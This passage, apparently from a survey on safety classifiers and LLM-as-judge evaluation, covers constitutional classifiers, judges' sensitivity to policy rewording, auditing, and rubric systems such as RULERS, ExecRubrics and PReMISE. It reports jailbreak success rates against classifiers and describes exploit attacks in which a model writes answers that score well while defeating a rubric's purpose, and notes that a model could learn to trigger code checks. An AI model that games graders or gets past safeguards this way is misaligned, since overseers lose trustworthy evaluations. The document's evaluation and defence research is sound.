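1. People write the harmful and harmless categories.
2. A language model without the usual safety training generates requests and answers in each category.
3. Software varies them by translating, paraphrasing and disguising them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.
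4. One classifier learns from these examples to screen requests, and another learns to screen answers as the model writes them.

In automated tests on chemical weapons, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. They also blocked more attacks, caused fewer extra refusals and used less compute than three classifiers that Sharma and colleagues made by prompting a larger model. This supports OpenAI's view that dedicated training can perform better on a specific risk. The comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from learning from the constitution, because the training data also included simulated attacks and harmless requests from other sources.

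Changing the policy takes more work than editing a prompt but less than relabelling by hand. Developers revise the constitution, generate new examples and train again.

An outsider can inspect the constitution if the company publishes it. Sharma and colleagues print the one for chemical weapons, including a long list of harmless topics such as high-school chemistry and food preservation, but they withhold some details of the method for security reasons. They say that the categories make the classifiers' intended behaviour interpretable. The actual behaviour may differ, because the generated examples may represent a category badly and training may produce a boundary that matches neither the category nor the examples. Readers therefore need test cases to learn what the classifier actually blocks.

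The newer version relies less directly on the written rules. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that first checks all traffic with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger check. In the experiments of *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the probes learned from the scores of another constitutional classifier, which had itself learned from examples shaped by the rules. The system refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of use and added only about 1% to computing costs.

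### When someone rewords the policy

A classifier that reads its policy can also react to wording that should make no difference. The survey by Chen and colleagues concludes that judges broadly have this problem, citing *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026). In that study, judges read records of AI agents' actions and labelled them safe or unsafe under a written policy. The researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning, and three people had to agree that each rewrite preserved six features, including the policy's scope and exceptions. Like Bellibatlu and colleagues, the researchers subtracted the label changes that came from repeating the same prompt.

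They also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts. The table shows the effect of moving the exceptions to the front of the policy and the share of verdicts that changed under the lenient policy.

| Judge | Exceptions moved (points) | Strict policy made lenient |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.1 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.6 | 35.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.4 | 32.0% |
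| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.7 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.8 | 59.0% |

In Weng and colleagues' results, the lenient policy changed at least 32% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe, while rewrites that preserved the policy's meaning had effects of at most 10.4 points. These figures contradict their claim that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. The smaller effect is still a practical problem, because an editor who tidies up a policy could unintentionally reverse one verdict in eleven.

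The strongest judge, GPT-5.6-sol, was no more likely to change its verdict after a rewrite than when it repeated the same judgment. The study still rates it "fragile", mainly because 31% of its changed verdicts came from equivalent rewrites of clear cases. Since rewriting had no more effect than repetition, those changes look like ordinary noise, which judging each case several times could reduce. The survey's conclusion therefore fits the four cheaper judges better than the strongest one.

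A judge's verdicts can be stable but wrong. In one example from the study, a judge repeatedly called an agent's behaviour unsafe even though the agent had correctly refused a clearly illegal request. Moving the exceptions changed the verdict to safe, which seems right.

When the researchers repeated the test with a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least affected of the four cheaper judges to the most affected. Developers should therefore test rewrites of the policy they use. Rewording the policy doesn't affect a classifier that has already been trained, although the policy's original wording may have influenced the people or models that labelled the training examples.

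### Cost, change and the person affected

Checking every message against a written policy takes a lot of computing power. During some launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of its total computing power to safety reasoning. To limit this, it uses small trained classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner reviews. If a small classifier uses 1 unit of computing power per message, a model that reads the policy uses 100, and the classifier passes on 2% of messages, the average is 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units per message instead of 100.

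This arrangement can weaken the main advantage of a written policy. If the gaming forum's first classifier has learned to treat warnings about cheats as acceptable, they will never reach the policy reader, and deleting the exception from the policy will not affect them. The first stage should therefore select posts by topic, such as anything about cheating, and let the second stage decide whether they break a rule. OpenAI describes using its small classifiers in this way for biology and self-harm.

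Explanations matter to users because even good classifiers make many mistakes when harmful posts are rare. When Gemini applied the written policy to random Bluesky posts, only 55% of the posts it flagged were harmful by the researchers' labels. A trained classifier can give a user whose post was removed a category and a score, while a model that reads a written policy can cite a rule, and the user can reply that an exception applies.

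The rule a judge cites may not be what produced its verdict, just as other judges' written reasons may not reflect how they reached theirs. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include statements that do not reflect the policy it received. A moderator should therefore check that the cited rule applies to the post before sending the explanation to the person who wrote the post.

A rule can be real and relevant and still leave the verdict open. On one crude insult about Christ, Gemma 4 cited the rules on intolerance and Qwen3.5 cited the rules on rudeness. Two of the researchers reviewed such disagreements and chose the better decision, but they agreed with each other with a kappa of only 0.27. In these cases a citation gives the writer something specific to dispute, but the platform has to decide what its rule means.

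## How can an outsider audit a judge?

A user whose post is removed can use the cited rule to dispute that decision. But an auditor has to assess the judge's verdicts as a whole, often without help from the company that runs the judge. An auditor needs five things to do this.

| What the auditor needs | What nobody can check without it |
|---|---|
| The exact criteria and the full prompt | Whether a disputed verdict follows from the instructions the judge received |
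| The judge model, its version and settings, and the date | Whether a repeated test uses the same judge |
| The rule for combining verdicts | Whether the total follows from the parts, and whether another reasonable rule would change the ranking |
| The judged outputs, with a verdict and evidence for each criterion | Whether an output earned a particular point |
| Cases that people have labelled, including faults that the rubric's authors did not foresee | Whether the verdicts are right, and what the rubric misses |

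Open tools such as Petri and Bloom let outsiders read the definitions their judges apply, which covers much of the first item. The version matters because a new release can rank the same outputs differently, and the combination rule matters because two formulas can turn the same verdicts into different scores. If the judge gives its own overall verdict instead of using a formula, the auditor can at least measure schematic adherence, which is how well the criterion scores predict that verdict.

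The labelled cases are the hardest item to supply. Some labellers should work without the judge's rubric, or they will overlook what it omits. The cases should also include unexpected behaviour, such as the unlisted exploit in Kezendirane's office task that Gemini never flagged.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) turns much of this into a form for developers, with 45 questions on five cards. Developers who fill it in give every final prompt, the model's version and date of access, and how the score is calculated, and they say whether the trial data included hard cases. They also report things that a finished rubric doesn't show, such as what the criteria miss and whether they changed the criteria after tuning the judge. These records are needed because companies update or withdraw models without notice, and some published studies name their judge only as "ChatGPT".

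The cards help an auditor less than they help a careful developer. They record what the developer reports, which need not include the judged outputs or the evidence behind each verdict. The closest question to this is whether the developer presents "non-aggregated results". Chehbouni and colleagues also derived the questions from a review of earlier work, not from a trial with developers.

### A defect that written rules made findable

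In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) had most of the items on the auditor's list and used them to overturn the study's first result. Twelve models solved maths word problems in eleven languages, and Claude Sonnet 5 looked for evidence of several faults in their work, checking for each one separately. One was "compositional collapse", in which a model notices a required part of the problem and later drops or misuses it. Another was "reasoning drift", in which a model starts correctly but then makes an error that spreads. A program then gave each failure a single label by checking the faults in a fixed order and stopping at the first match.

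The program checked for collapse first, and collapse was the leading category for all 12 models. But half of the 1,546 failures had evidence of more than one fault, nearly always collapse and drift together. When Beesetty checked for drift first, the leading category changed for 11 of the models. Depending on the order of the checks, the share of failures labelled as collapse ranged from 26% to 76%.

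Beesetty could discover this by reordering the checks and recounting, without running a model again, because the order was written down and each fault had its own quoted evidence. If Claude Sonnet 5 had only named the main fault in each transcript, a bias toward one label would have been much harder to find.

The written order could not show whether the evidence was right, so Beesetty asked native speakers to review 179 transcripts. They agreed with the inspector almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.93), but barely more than chance on whether a wrong answer showed collapse (0.09). A second set of native speakers then reviewed the wrong answers, and the two sets agreed with each other at 0.66 on the 121 cases that both had labelled clearly. This suggests that people can apply the category fairly consistently, so vagueness alone does not explain the low agreement with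 the inspector.

The inspector and the reviewers had different instructions. The inspector's definition also covered parts of the problem that a model had "invented", and its instructions were to look for every fault in every transcript. The reviewers answered one yes-or-no question and had an example to guide them. When Beesetty gave Claude Sonnet 5 the reviewers' instructions, its kappa with the second set of reviewers rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on the 106 cases where it also gave a clear label. An auditor who knew the model's name but not its prompt would probably have blamed the model for the low agreement.

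Some of the disagreement came from translation errors in the test. One problem asks what percentage of 900 puppies have spots, and the reference answer is 801/900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out the words indicating that 702 of the puppies have spots, so the right answer to the translated question was 99/900, or 11%. Across 32 responses to this problem and a similar one in those languages, the inspector recorded collapse 27 times, while the two sets of reviewers recorded it 4 and 8 times. Beesetty found the missing words by reading the disputed items, since the scores alone would not have revealed them.

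The study covers eight kinds of school maths problem and one newly invented category, so other classifications of errors may be more stable. But any classifier that stops at the first match has the same weakness, and reordering its checks takes almost no effort.

### A locked rubric with quotations

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, build several of the auditor's items into the judging process. Their system, RULERS, scores a text in three stages:

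1. A language model turns a human-written rubric into a checklist of 20 items. Software stores the checklist with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and the judge uses the same checklist for every text in the task.
2. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and quotes passages as evidence. Software checks that each quotation appears word for word in the sentence the judge cites.
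3. A formula fitted to 200 texts with human scores converts the results into a final score.

The second stage scores each quality, such as organisation, by the share of available points its items earned. If five items receive 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the share is 6/10. On a scale from 1 to 6, that becomes 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4. The third stage combines the quality scores and converts the result to the human scale. An essay whose combined score is higher than that of 70% of the calibration essays receives roughly the score at the 70th percentile of the human scores.

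The hash lets an auditor confirm which checklist the judge used, if the developer recorded the hash with the scores. The checklist may still be a poor interpretation of the rubric. When Hong and colleagues repeated the first stage three times for a rubric on summaries, the number of items that required a direct quotation averaged 11.7 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Locking keeps one of these versions in use, but it may not be the best one.

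Similarly, software can check that a quotation appears in the essay, but not that it supports the verdict. A judge might decide that an essay clearly answers counterarguments and quote a sentence that only repeats the essay's main claim. The software would accept the quotation. A person could see the problem within seconds, which is much quicker than searching the whole essay. The published prompt template asks for quotations for each quality, not for each of the 20 items, so some items may still lack their own evidence.

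To measure agreement with human scores, Hong and colleagues used a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily:

weighted kappa = 1 − Σ w·O / Σ w·E

Here O is how often each pair of scores occurs, E is how often it would occur by chance, and w is the squared difference between the two scores, divided by the square of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 6, a one-point error counts 1/25 as much as a five-point error.

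RULERS agreed with the human scores more closely than any of four other methods in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and judge model. However, the other methods had no calibration stage in that comparison. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models, all from 2024. The table gives weighted kappa for GPT-4o-mini, including results for a direct overall score with the same kind of calibration and for versions of RULERS with one part removed.

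| Method | School essays | Summaries | Language learners' essays | Descriptions of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct score | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| One direct score, calibrated | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| RULERS | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| RULERS without locking | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| RULERS without quotations | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| RULERS without matching to the human scale | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

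Calibrating the direct score closes between a third and just over half of the gap to RULERS. Hong and colleagues conclude that calibration alone does not explain the advantage. That is true of this comparison, but calibration may explain more than the table suggests, because the direct method gives the formula only one number to adjust, while RULERS gives it a score for each quality. With RULERS, the formula can therefore learn how human markers weigh organisation against language. Those learned weights are part of the judge's standard although nobody wrote them down, and an auditor needs them as much as the checklist.

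Removing any part lowered agreement on all four datasets. Most of the drops are small compared with the sampling error, and only the drop from 0.61 to 0.50 clearly exceeds it. The main reason to use locking and quotations is therefore that they make verdicts checkable. The experiments did not measure that benefit, since nobody tested whether the quotations helped people find mistakes.

### Criteria as code

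Even with a locked checklist, a language model still decides whether a text meets each item. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) removes the model from that step. A language model translates each written criterion into a Python function once, and the resulting program scores every answer. For example, if a patient's question mentions a penicillin allergy, the program can switch to allergy rules, give points for suitable alternatives and deduct points for recommending amoxicillin without a warning.

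The program gives the same answer the same score every time, as long as the software libraries it calls stay the same. An auditor can read each rule, edit one and see which scores change, without access to the judge's model. The fastest programs took about 0.009 seconds per answer, compared with 1.7 seconds for a language-model judge.

Dhole and colleagues tested how often each method preferred the better of two answers. For each dataset, three models each wrote programs in three ways, with or without text-analysis tools, for a total of nine programs.

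| Method | Medical answers | Arguments | Assistant replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 without a rubric | 64% | 90% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | 52% | 76% | 62% |
| Nine programs, worst to best | 40% to 53% | 67% to 91% | 58% to 75% |

The best program did better than the written criteria on every dataset, but a different program was best each time, and a developer needs labelled cases to choose one. On medical answers, even the best program was hardly more accurate than a coin toss. Code can check whether an answer mentions chest pain or an ambulance, but it has more difficulty checking whether the advice is sound. A fairly weak judge also applied the written criteria, so the comparison is little evidence of how code would do against a strong model using the same rubric.

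Code makes some mistakes easy to find. In one program for scoring medical answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set the maximum score for accuracy at 20, although the available points added up to 19. An auditor can catch this by adding up the points. Checking whether the code measures what the written criterion meant takes more work, because the model that wrote the code had to decide which words or patterns would count as "accurate". Dhole and colleagues did not test whether people find the programs easy to read. They warn that a model could learn to trigger the checks without giving a good answer, since the code shows exactly what earns points.

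### Inferring standards that nobody declared

Some judges come with no criteria to lock or translate. If an auditor can collect enough of such a judge's verdicts, it may be possible to work backwards to a list of principles that reproduces them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) sets out a method for choices between two answers. It looks for the list of at most n principles with the highest

agreement = share of pairs on which a model that follows the list makes the original choice

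A language model first proposes principles that could explain the choices. Software then groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The method tests the remaining principles against the choices and keeps those that fit them well. The result is a short constitution that a person can read, and it may reveal biases as well as sensible standards.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, Auto-Rubric, which needs only a few pairs of answers and arranges the inferred criteria in a hierarchy. The method is meant to turn a reward model's implicit signals into a rubric.

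A principle can predict a judge's verdicts without causing them. Suppose a judge always picks the longer of two answers, and in 80 of 100 pairs the longer answer also cites more sources. The principle "prefer the answer with more sources" then reproduces 80% of the verdicts, although the judge ignores sources. The other 20 pairs would expose the error, because the principle mispredicts all of them. If the sample contains no such pairs, the auditor has to make some by adding sources to short answers or padding long ones, and then rerun the judge. Marioriyad and colleagues used an experiment of this kind, with invented dates, to show what had influenced Claude 3 Haiku's choices.

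The list is also limited to principles that the proposing model generated. If none of them mentions length, testing them will not show whether length affects the verdicts. The model that follows the list also has its own preferences, and might reproduce most of the verdicts without the list, so the agreement figure means little until the auditor measures that baseline.

### Four tests for a rubric

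Roy and colleagues' own system, PReMISE, also derives criteria from people's choices between answers. On one dataset it reduced thousands of candidate criteria to 20. The system can then audit any general rubric, whoever wrote it, in four ways:

- Structure: three AI judges vote on whether each criterion covers a single behaviour, avoids contradictions, needs nothing outside the record, is concrete enough to apply and makes clear when it applies.
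- Reliability: the tests measure whether different judges agree, whether one judge repeats its verdicts and whether rewording a criterion changes the scores.
- Fit to preferences: a judge reads the rubric and predicts which answers people preferred in new pairs. Further measures show how often the criteria apply and whether they measure different things.
- Resistance to exploitation: a model reads a criterion and writes answers meant to score well while defeating its purpose.

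In the last test, DeepSeek-V3 scores each attack from 0 to 10, and a third model, which does not see that score, decides whether the answer is a genuine exploit. The measure is

success rate = attacks that score at least 7 and are confirmed exploits / all attacks

If 300 of 500 attacks score at least 7 and the third model confirms 232 of those, the success rate is 46.4%.

The table gives averages over four sets of human preferences. AgentEval is a method that writes criteria from a description of the task.

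| Source of the rubric | Structure (0 to 5) | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Human choices predicted | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 3.4 | 0.56 | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.9 | 0.32 | 68.7% | 29.7% |
| AgentEval | 3.4 | 0.58 | 68.2% | 33.0% |
| PReMISE, first version | 4.2 | 0.53 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| PReMISE, repaired to fit preferences | 3.8 | 0.50 | 68.6% | 43.2% |
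| PReMISE, repaired against exploits | 4.4 | 0.52 | 64.9% | 36.0% |

No source did best on every test. The differences in predicting human choices are also less impressive than they look, because judges could predict those choices without a rubric. Roy and colleagues tested three judges with two prompt formats, and in one of the six combinations the judge without a rubric mostly failed to return usable verdicts. Across the other five, judges without a rubric predicted 68.7% of people's choices on average, and judges with the rubric repaired to fit preferences predicted 68.5%. The repair dropped criteria on which the preferred answer seldom scored higher. This made judges more accurate than they were with the first version, but only about as accurate as they were without a rubric. A rubric's success at prediction therefore doesn't show that the judge relied on it.

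Agreement among judges didn't predict resistance to exploitation either. The rubrics from Inverse Constitutional AI had nearly the highest agreement but were the easiest to exploit. Auto-Rubric's had the lowest agreement and were the hardest to exploit, while AgentEval's did well on both. Judges can agree because they all make the same mistake. In Roy and colleagues' example, a vague rubric asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer, and a fluent reply invents a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30 days for electronics. Three judges who were all impressed by this reply would agree perfectly despite being wrong.

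A low success rate for attacks can also be misleading. On one dataset, Auto-Rubric's criteria applied to only 3% of prompts, so an attacker seldom had a criterion to exploit. More specific criteria can be easier to attack because an attacker can learn from them what to imitate. For example, if a criterion requires evidence for every claim, an attacker can fill an answer with citations that do not support its claims.

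PReMISE repairs a rubric against exploits by collecting cases in which a criterion failed and having a language model propose edits from a fixed set of seven kinds. These include adding a clause on what not to reward, capping the score when there is a serious fault, and splitting a criterion in two. The system accepts an edit only if, on held-out cases, fewer attacks succeed and reliability does not fall. This cut the attack success rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement among judges fell only from 0.531 to 0.519. When Roy and colleagues dropped the reliability condition, the success rate fell to 29.9% and agreement to 0.488.

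This is a useful improvement, but more than a third of the attacks still succeeded. The repaired rubrics also averaged 18 criteria instead of 20, so some of the gain may come from dropping weak criteria rather than from better wording. The rates are approximate. When three people checked 42 high-scoring answers, they confirmed 16 of the 22 that the third model had labeled as exploits and found three that it had missed. The comparison before and after the repair is more trustworthy than either rate, provided the edits did not change the kinds of answers the third model misjudges.

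Even with the repair, the auditor still needs labelled cases from the setting where the judge will work. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that edits to a rubric can pass a benchmark check and still shift a judge's verdicts away from human preferences on other data.
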